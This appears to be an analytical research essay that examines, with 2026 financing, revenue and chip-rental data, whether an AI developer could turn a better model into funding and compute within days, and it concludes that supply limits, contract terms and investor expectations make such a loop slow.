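By 1 April, almost five weeks after the announcement, Amazon and SoftBank had paid $25 billion of their $80 billion, or 31 percent. In the 2025 deal, SoftBank paid a quarter of its share within about a month and the rest almost nine months after committing.

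Before signing, an investor carries out due diligence, in which its lawyers, accountants and engineers check what the company owns, earns and can do. After signing, the investor often pays in instalments, called tranches. This lets it hold money back until the company has met certain conditions, and gives it time to find the money. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a gap until longer-term funds arrive, a month after it signed its deal with OpenAI. It borrowed the first $10 billion on the day it paid OpenAI, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Conditions can also bring a payment forward. SoftBank noted that its last payment might fall due sooner if OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange.

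Anthropic's offering took more than five months to prepare, but the money arrived all at once. The company had sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by 1 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and published the prospectus on 26 October. It could not sell shares until the SEC declared the registration effective. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the price range. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering would be 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, and seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic received about $118 billion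 before fees on 20 November, excluding the proceeds from shares that existing holders sold.

So investors added roughly $20 billion to the sale within a day, the same sum as in the story. But they had already had three weeks to study the prospectus, and the whole process took more than five months. A listed company can sell further shares much faster, because buyers already have a market price and published accounts. The story's two days are therefore not absurd for a developer that has done the slow preparation beforehand.

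Investors can also lose interest within weeks. On 31 October, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that OpenAI had lowered its target for a new round by $10 billion, as some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares. About a week later, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

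### Credit from suppliers, and money in the bank

A developer can sometimes get chips without first raising the cash to buy them. With supplier credit, the seller delivers the chips now and collects payment later. Or a separate company can borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to the developer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a leasing deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect some of the lenders if the chips were worth less than expected. As of June 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

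Such a lease merges the loop's first two steps, since the money goes straight to the chip seller. It isn't obviously faster, because the lenders still have to be convinced that they will be repaid. The lease also ties the developer's funding to companies that control its hardware. Several of the suppliers that bought Anthropic's shares will presumably get back some of the money they invested as orders.

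The fastest source is money the developer already has. On 30 September, before the share offering, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is almost fifteen times its compute and infrastructure expense for the preceding quarter, which the research firm Sacra puts at $9.9 billion. A company in this position could start the first round of reinvestment without raising more money from investors.

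But much of this money is already committed. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The payments are due over many years, so the company could spend its cash early and raise more later, at the risk that investors will no longer be willing to provide it when the payments are due.

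### What revenue contributes

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the increase in dollars shrank from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion.

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $1.3 billion a week, so collecting $20 billion would have taken about fifteen weeks if the company had saved all of it. But operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, more than revenue did, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to compute that the company bought at short notice and at a higher price. Another $2 billion of the expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees'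 charitable donations.

Operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs, is a better measure of what a company can newly reinvest. Sacra puts Anthropic's at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would take more than two years to accumulate $20 billion.

The $6.6 billion understates how much revenue contributes to the loop, because it excludes what Anthropic had already spent on research compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Sacra's figures imply about $8.9 billion for all compute, so the two sources must define their categories differently. By either count, Anthropic spent much more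 on research compute than on serving customers. It is already reinvesting most of what it earns, which leaves little extra to redirect when a better AI appears.

Revenue doesn't always grow. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

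### Why a better AI doesn't sell at once

Some customers can start spending more on the day a new model is released. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. A business that has already connected its software to Claude can switch to the new model without signing anything.

New customers take longer. A bank that wants to use an AI on its clients' accounts has to agree on a contract, check the security and find the money in its budget. Its programmers then have to connect the AI to the bank's systems, and its staff have to learn when to rely on it. Caballero's May 2026 paper, *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, cites research by McElheran and colleagues, which found that adopting AI could make industrial firms perform worse before they improved. Hanson expected this kind of slow market acceptance for emulations. A much better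 model might shorten the technical work by doing it itself, but it can't speed up approval by the bank's risk committee.

Trust matters even to customers who are already connected. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to data retention issues affecting its Fable model, users' dislike of several of its other models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Competition also affects prices. Nolan reports that lower prices for new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Customers were getting a better product for less money, so better AI raised revenue by less than it otherwise would have.

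A developer also needs compute to serve its customers, and a chip that is serving them isn't doing research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If a developer can quickly turn that money into chips, using one chip for sales could pay for several more. But if new chips take months to arrive, selling only takes compute away from research in the meantime. A developer trying to complete the loop in a week might therefore do better to sell less of its new AI, even though sales are supposed to finance the next turn of the loop.

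### Proof that other people can see

Investors want proof of a breakthrough before they invest, so a developer that wants to raise money quickly may have to reveal enough to alert rivals and governments.

A public offering reveals the most about a developer. In a prospectus that was 421 pages long by Williams's count, Anthropic disclosed its revenue, its compute commitments and its plan to have AI improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, the company also said it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this. The confidential draft kept the details private for a while, but the plan's existence was public from June.

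A private deal involves fewer people, but the investors who can supply $20 billion quickly are often competitors that the developer would rather not tell about its plans. Google and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic while selling their own AI. SpaceX, which rents its supercomputers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, also develops models that compete with Claude. A confidentiality agreement can stop these companies from passing on what they learn, but they could still realise that they need to speed up their own work.

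The developer could show what the AI does without explaining how it works, for instance by having it solve problems whose answers investors can check. This would keep the method secret but reveal that the breakthrough has happened. Careful investors would also want to know much that a demonstration doesn't show, such as how much the AI costs to run and how soon a rival could match it. Investors who have known the company for years may accept less evidence than new ones and so invest sooner.

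A developer can also avoid the problem by raising the money before it makes the breakthrough, as AI companies already do. A developer that sells shares while keeping a finished breakthrough secret will get too low a price for them, but it may care more about avoiding delay than about the price. Secrecy also creates a legal risk in the United States, where a company that offers shares to the public must not hide facts that would matter to buyers.

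### Quiet ways to make money

An AI might also earn money without investors or publicity. Suppose a developer gives it $10 billion to trade with, and it makes 1 percent a day after costs. That return would be spectacular, multiplying the money about twelvefold in a year of trading. But the AI would make only about $510 million in the first week, and it would take fourteen weeks to double the original sum.

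Borrowing would increase trading profits, but a lender would want to know about the strategy. Larger trades also move prices against the trader, because only a limited number of people will buy or sell at the current price. A strategy that earns 1 percent a day on $10 million may therefore earn a much lower percentage on $10 billion. Brokers, exchanges and regulators can see very large positions, so trading on this scale wouldn't stay secret for long.

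Shulman's idea of selling digital goods online doesn't scale either. The developer would need to sell a billion games, books or software products at $20 each to take in $20 billion within a week. Online shops also usually keep a share of the price and don't pay out immediately. These routes might finance a small group that needs a few million dollars, but they would hardly matter to a company with Anthropic's budget, which can use money it already has without telling anybody why.

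### Investment that depends on belief

Investors in AI companies are paying mainly for the earnings they expect later. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, examines what happens when such expectations are too high. In the model, a high valuation causes investment, and the capital bought with that investment can remain after the valuation falls.

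Let *K* be the stock of capital and *q* its market price divided by the cost of replacing it. The capital stock then grows at the rate

*ψ* log *q* − *δ*

where *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out and *ψ* measures how strongly investment responds to prices. If *δ* is 10 percent a year and *ψ* is 0.5, for example, the stock stays constant when *q* is about 1.22. If optimism pushes *q* up to 1.5, the stock grows by about 10 percent a year.

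In the model, AI is capital that does the work of people. As firms install more of it, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the long-run interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to hold more capital. The economy can therefore settle in a state with little AI capital and a high interest rate, or in one with a lot of AI capital and a low interest rate. Above a threshold between the two, the high-capital state sustains itself, but investors who start in the low-capital state and forecast correctly will never move the economy past that threshold.

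Excessive optimism can. Caballero supposes that investors believe capital will earn an extra return *x* each year, which it doesn't in fact earn. As disappointing results come in, the belief fades:

*x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)*

*x₀* is the initial belief and *h₀* is how fast investors learn at the start. The boom continues only while *x* stays above a required minimum, which is constant until firms have enough capital to start using AI in place of workers. The minimum then falls linearly as capital accumulates, reaching zero at the threshold.

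Suppose investors initially expect an extra 6 percentage points a year, and the boom lasts only while they expect at least 4. Their expectation falls to 4 points after one year if *h₀* is 0.5 per year, and after three months if it is 2. If firms haven't begun replacing workers with AI by then, valuations fall at once, and the extra capital gradually wears out without being replaced. If firms have begun, the expectation needed to sustain the boom is already falling, and the boom may reach the threshold in time.

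In the May version of Caballero's paper, the high valuations are rational as long as investors share the same optimistic expectations, and a self-fulfilling loss of confidence can cause a crash. In the July revision, the optimists are wrong about the extra return. In both versions, optimism has to last until enough capital is in place.

Caballero's model describes a whole economy over years, and its numbers are illustrative. It has no competing developers and no AI that improves itself, so it can't predict whether one company could finance a takeoff. But it explains how investors could pay for a lot of AI capital before that capital earns enough to justify its price, and why timing would matter so much.

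### When investors already expect the next model

When investors fund a developer based on the progress they expect, a better AI brings in new money only if it is better than they expected. So *a* in the simple loop, which measures how much the developer's budget responds to its AI's capability, isn't fixed. It could be large after a surprising improvement and close to zero after one that investors had already paid for.

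A developer's valuation does not always follow its revenue. Early reports put Anthropic's revenue growth during the third quarter at about 45 percent, yet Mowshowitz notes that the company's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. He thinks the fall was small only because people already knew about the company's difficulties. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $730 billion in February, although its revenue that autumn was reportedly flat.

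A loop that ran in days would also give investors evidence much faster than Caballero's does. If each new AI were clearly better than the last, the evidence would strengthen their belief, unlike in his baseline case, where the extra return never appears. But a single disappointing model could stop the funding within a week, perhaps before the chips from the previous round had arrived. The developer would still have to pay for most of the compute it had ordered, while its customers would have no matching obligation to keep buying. Many of Anthropic's customers, for example, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own commitments came to as much as $750 billion.

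## How much compute can money buy, and how soon?

On the Wednesday of the opening story, the developer rents every spare AI chip it can find, but in the spring of 2026 it would have found almost none. A developer can buy more compute within days only if the chips already exist and someone else is willing to stop using them. Otherwise, companies have to make the chips, put them in a building and bring in enough power, which takes months or years.

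### How many chips are there?

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that does 2.5 times as many calculations per second counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

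Global AI compute capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). But that average includes the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales of new compute were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, those sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to a newer estimate from Epoch AI.

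These figures allow a rough guess at today's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million arrived that year. If 2026 brings 2.5 times as many, the year-end total will be about 40 million. Growth of 3.3-fold would make it about 50 million. The examples below use 45 million.

Even 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips is only about 2.3 percent a week. A developer that somehow got every new chip in the world for a week would receive the equivalent of about a fortieth of the existing stock, so a reinvestment loop that takes only days has to use chips that are already running.

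A rich developer that tried to spend its money on compute within a week would run out of chips to rent long before it ran out of money. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, renting one chip for a week costs $504. At that price, $81 billion, the size of Anthropic's base share offering, would pay for about 160 million chips, more than three times as many as exist. The $20 billion in the story would pay for about 40 million, or nearly all that exist.

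### Hours to days: taking chips from customers

A developer's fastest source of extra compute for research is the chips it already uses to serve customers. It can reassign them within hours by slowing its service or limiting how much each customer may use. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center for 220,000 GPUs* reports that when Anthropic secured more chips in May 2026, it doubled some usage limits for its programming tool and stopped slowing the service for some subscribers at busy times. Anthropic could presumably reverse those changes just as quickly to free chips for research.

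Anthropic would gain little research compute by moving chips away from serving customers. By Kahn's figures, it spent about four times as much on research compute as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If its chips were divided in the same proportions, moving all the customer-serving chips to research would increase research compute by only about 25 percent. Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion a week in revenue at the third quarter's rate, and customers who left might not come back. A developer that used half its chips to serve customers could double its research compute this way, but it would also have to give up all its sales.

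AI developers had little spare compute to take from customers in early 2026 anyway. In April, Tunguz (2026) wrote in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that the compute shortage was causing outages at Anthropic and had forced OpenAI to cancel products.

A developer can also pause a training run and use its chips to run copies of a finished model. That could increase the number of copies much more than shutting out customers would, but it delays the next model.

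### Days to weeks: renting idle chips

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. With on-demand rental, customers pay a fixed price and keep the machine as long as they like. Spot rental is for capacity that would otherwise be idle, and the provider can usually take it back at short notice.

In normal times, renting compute is quick. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that a customer could reserve up to 1,024 of Google's AI chips at most three days ahead, and that Amazon would reserve 512 chips for up to two weeks. That many chips is plenty for a university laboratory but adds very little for a company that already has hundreds of thousands.

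By early 2026, even small orders were hard to fill. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps customers find chips to rent, describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of chip. When the firm looked for just 64 older Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had nothing available. Some customers bid $14 an hour for Amazon's spot machines with B200s, which are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Customers who had on-demand machines kept them even as prices rose, presumably because they feared they wouldn't get them back.

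The shortage persisted into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. But in November, SpaceX cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips to about what its largest customers pay, according to a SemiAnalysis finding relayed by SpaceX资讯 (2026), a Chinese news feed for SpaceX shareholders, in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, expects curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free more capacity for American developers.

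The table shows how much the price depends on the chip and the contract. The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher has since updated. The B200 and B300 prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

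| Chip and contract | Date | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100, recorded transactions | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| H100, median advertised price | Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 |
| H100, prepaid block at Amazon | October 2026 | $5.97 |
| B200, rental index | 28 November 2026 | $9.52 |
| B300, rental index | 28 November 2026 | $10.85 |
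| Blackwell, small groups at SpaceX | Before the November cut | $15 to $15.50 |
| Blackwell, small groups at SpaceX | After the cut | $10 to $12 |

If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, its price is about $3.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, so $3 is a reasonable round number, if slightly low. The price indexes don't agree well, though. One put the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, at $6.53 in late November. Even at $6 an hour, $81 billion would rent 80 million chips for a week.

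### Weeks to months: short contracts and other people's leases

The fastest large transfer of compute on record took about a month, not counting the negotiations, which presumably took some time too. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built for its own models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as expecting more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts "within the month".

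SpaceX's share prospectus (excerpted in Willison, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. The price also covers some capacity at a second site. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can't count on having the chips for three years.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 holds about 276,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. One of the richest developers, dealing with an owner that wanted to rent out an entire site, got only that much in a month.

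Anthropic then bought much more on short contracts. According to the company's filing, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it received $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and paid "significantly more" for it than under multi-year agreements. This was equivalent to about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, which rose by 77 percent in three months. SpaceX's large customers reportedly pay $10 to $12 an hour for each Blackwell chip, and at that price $5 billion would rent roughly 190,000 to 230,000 chips for a quarter. Anthropic's compute probably grew by less than 77 percent, because the new compute was more expensive.

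Paying more did get Anthropic the compute sooner, but the increase was less than a doubling in three months. Anthropic intends to replace these chips with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available.

A developer can also take over a lease that someone else no longer wants. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers dividing up their rented machines and subletting them. In November, SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease. SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour, well below the market price, for delivery in early 2027. Although the chips were already installed, a new tenant would have had to wait more than a month for them.

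Most large contracts are much longer than the developer in the story would want. SemiAnalysis found that most large cloud companies specialising in AI chips prefer to rent them out for at least a year, ideally two or three, while AI developers often sign for four or five years to secure enormous clusters. Renting 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the assumed world total, for a year at $3 an hour would cost about $118 billion. That is about as much as Anthropic received in November from its public share offering and its private sale of shares to suppliers. A developer that needs chips for only a week may have to pay for a year, so the length of the contract can matter more than the hourly price.

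### Months to years: new chips, buildings and power

Developers that buy large numbers of chips usually wait about half a year to get them. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September.

Colossus 1 is the best-known example of how quickly a company can build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reconstructs its history from satellite images, company statements and official filings. Construction started on 24 April 2024 in a former Electrolux building. By 2 September, 131 days later (the usual figure for the build is 122), the site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It reached 200,000 after another five and a half months and 276,000 in July 2025, at a cost of about $12.9 billion.

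After that, power and cooling limited how much compute the site could run. In September 2025 the satellite images showed a third substation that looked finished but didn't seem to be connected, and workers replacing cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the site could then run only about 209,000 H100-equivalents and didn't recover until November. Roughly a quarter of the compute xAI had paid for was probably unusable for about two months.

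Larger sites since then have taken longer. OpenAI's campus at Abilene in Texas was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, about two years after work started. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of compute growth, puts the cost at $22 to $28 billion. If the builders kept to that schedule, Abilene gained an average of about 1,500 H100-equivalents a day, twice the daily rate of Colossus 1 over its first 131 days. However, its owner had to commit to the project much further in advance. Meta expects to finish an even larger site, Hyperion, in 2029 or 2030, four or five years after planning began.

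The delays get longer further up the supply chain. The machines that chip factories need take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then the factory has to install them and learn to use them with few defects. More processors help only if there is also enough memory and enough capacity for packaging, which means mounting processor and memory together as one unit. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. The commenter thought that AI's share was growing as fast as packaging and memory allowed.

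Memory became seriously scarce in early 2026. SemiAnalysis projected that contract prices for two common types would reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by even more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. The shortage thus reduced the supply of complete servers, which pushed up the rent on existing ones.

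Power can take even longer to secure. Large American power plants have typically taken two to six years to build. Developers can avoid some of this delay by using gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, but demand from data centres has pushed up turbine prices too.

A signed contract doesn't guarantee that the compute will arrive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes with a right to cancel or depends on conditions, such as the supplier securing financing, a building or regulatory approval. One $34.9 billion commitment ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that earn money only from AI data centres. He competes with those companies, so he may have exaggerated. But if he is even partly right, a developer with plenty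 of cash could still wait a long time for compute because its supplier lacks the cash to deliver it.

### Do larger orders take longer?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth was likely to slow soon. Investors are unsure how much AI will earn, so they prefer to increase spending perhaps tenfold and see what that earns before deciding on the next increase. Each larger increase takes longer, so they also have to wait longer before each decision.

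The group illustrated the longer waits with these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
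| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, getting ten times as much compute takes about a year longer. Epoch AI calculated that these longer waits would delay a developer's trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035, though it acknowledged that the effect might be considerably smaller. Builders can sometimes go much faster, as they did with Colossus, and companies can shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money.

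The events of 2026 fit this only partly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the Colossus 1 lease was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, yet most of the chips were due within a month. People who wanted just 64 chips sometimes couldn't get them at any price they were willing to pay. The estimates describe how long it takes to create new compute. When a developer takes over existing compute, the wait depends mostly on whether the current user will leave, and less on the size of the order.

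Investors also committed to larger steps than Epoch AI expected. Anthropic committed to far more than ten times a year's compute spending, but its contracts let it reconsider at several points. It can leave the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. For its dedicated data centres, it reserves the buildings and power early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". The investment is still stepwise, though the steps are much larger and partly agreed in advance.

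Growth in compute isn't yet clearly slowing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. Sales of new compute have grown more slowly since 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown. These signs aren't statistically significant, though, and might only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at budgets. It estimates that the compute in the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold. Most of the growth comes from spending more. If budgets stopped growing, compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year, but it would take about 22 years to repeat the increase expected between 2022 and 2028. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit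 compute in future. Step two of the reinvestment loop therefore depends on step one delivering ever larger sums.

### What a large bid does to the price

When the number of chips is fixed, a developer can get more only if others use fewer, so it has to outbid some current users.

How much is enough depends on how badly the others need them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people reduce their use when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is *ε*, persuading others to give up a fraction *f* of all chips multiplies the price by

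*(1 − f)* to the power *−1/ε*

The table assumes an elasticity of 0.5, a starting price of $3 and 45 million H100-equivalents. For simplicity, it also assumes that other people are using all of them at first and that all of them can be rented.

| Share of the world's chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost of one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $3.70 | $2.8 billion |
| 50 percent | $12 | $45 billion |
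| 90 percent | $300 | $2 trillion |

On these assumptions, $81 billion would rent about 59 percent of the world's chips for a week, and the story's $20 billion would rent about 36 percent. Both are far fewer chips than the same money would rent at $3, but still an enormous amount of compute.

In the real market, the same money would buy much less compute. Google, Meta and other large companies own many chips that they don't rent out, and long contracts tie up most of the rest. A buyer who wants compute for a week can bid only on chips that someone is free to rent out or sublet, so even a small purchase can raise their price a lot. SemiAnalysis also thought that many users of AI tools were getting five to ten times as much value from them as they paid. If so, rents would have to rise a lot before those users cut back.

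Compute prices rose in 2026 as demand grew, even without any single enormous bid. The rent on an H100 under a one-year contract rose by almost 40 percent in five months, and Tunguz reported an increase of 48 percent in 60 days for Blackwell chips. Immediate access also became more expensive relative to longer contracts. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that B200 spot rents rose by 28 percent between May and November, compared with 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts.

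The November price cuts might help a developer in a hurry less than they seem to. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk as saying that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. A developer would need about forty groups of 5,000 to match Colossus 1's chip count, and each group might be in a different place.

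### When rented chips aren't ready to use

A developer could run copies of a finished model to do research in many small data centres, but it couldn't easily train a large new model across them. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so one slow connection can hold up all of them. A single copy of a finished model usually needs only a few closely connected chips.

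SpaceX had this problem with Colossus 1. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the company struggled with delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away. Old network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made things worse. xAI lists three types of Nvidia chip at the site. Anthropic planned to use the site to serve subscribers, and these weaknesses matter much less for that work.

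Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest comes from Google and Amazon. Each manufacturer's chips need different software, so a developer whose programs run only on Nvidia chips can't immediately use the others. A better AI might convert the programs faster than human programmers, but someone still has to test the result, because a small numerical error can ruin an experiment without causing an obvious failure. Anthropic already uses chips from all three companies, so it would find switching easier than most developers would.

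Moving the model itself is quick. If its files take up two terabytes, a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer them in under three minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours on the same connection.

Security could take longer. The new AI's files would be on machines that belong to someone else, in some cases a rival, and anyone who copied them would have the AI too. Careful engineers would want to check who can enter the building, who can log in to the machines and whether the files are encrypted. A developer in a hurry might skip these checks, but it would then risk losing its lead.

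### Why a small project could jump further

A developer with a share *x* of the world's compute can also grow its compute at most 1/*x*-fold by taking over what already exists, because it would then have all of it. The limit is tenfold for a developer with 10 percent and ten-thousandfold for one with 0.01 percent.

No developer will obtain all the compute it lacks, so a more realistic assumption is that it obtains a fraction *s* of the rest. Its compute then grows by a factor of 1 + *s*(1 − *x*)/*x*, where *x* is the share of all compute it already has. The table uses an *s* of 5 percent, which is still far more than Anthropic got from Colossus 1.

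| Share at the start | Growth if it takes everything | Growth if it gets 5 percent of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10-fold | 1.45-fold |
| 1 percent | 100-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.01 percent | 10,000-fold | 500-fold |

The leading developers are near the top of this table. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* estimates that at the end of 2024 Google had 21 percent of the world's compute, Meta 13 percent, OpenAI 5 percent and Anthropic 4 percent. OpenAI's compute then grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, which would bring its share to nearly 7 percent and lower its limit to about fifteenfold. A developer that grows faster than the rest of the industry in one turn of the loop has a lower limit in the next.

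The version of the hypothesis that takes days therefore suits a small project much better than an incumbent. The world has 45 million H100-equivalents. A project using 0.01 percent of them would have 4,500, which would cost about $2.3 million a week to rent at $3 an hour each. Its competitors would have hundreds or thousands of times as much compute, so it could have the world's best AI only if its design were extraordinarily efficient. With such a design, it could grow by orders of magnitude by renting hardware, as Bostrom imagined.

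A few rich backers could fund a hundredfold increase in compute, which would cost about $227 million a week before prices rose, but the project would still have to find the hardware. It would need 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than one and a half times what Colossus 1 holds, and most owners would want it to sign a contract for at least a year.

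## How does extra compute become faster thinking and more copies?

A developer that rents a large number of chips can use them to run more copies of its AI, make each copy faster, or let each copy reason for longer before it answers. Ten times the money buys close to ten times as many copies, as long as the chips are available, but far less than ten times the speed. A developer can always pay for longer reasoning, but each further improvement in the answers tends to cost several times as much as the one before.

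### Train once, run many

Developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI. A developer that trained a model on 30,000 chips can therefore run about a thousand copies of it on the same chips. The copies need no further training, whereas a hospital must train each surgeon separately.

Epoch AI expresses the advantage in a formula. If *T* is the compute spent on training and *I* the compute spent on inference, output is proportional to

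*I · T^c*

where *c* measures how well extra training can replace inference. The group's earlier work suggests a value around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling *I* alone doubles output, because twice as many copies are running. If *c* is 1, doubling both quadruples output, because the better-trained model also gets more done with each chip. In a loop that takes days, only the extra copies arrive in time, since training a large model usually takes weeks or months. Epoch AI also counts the assumption that twice as many AI workers produce twice as much among the unrealistic parts of its model.

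### How chips produce text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so how fast a copy of the model runs depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second.

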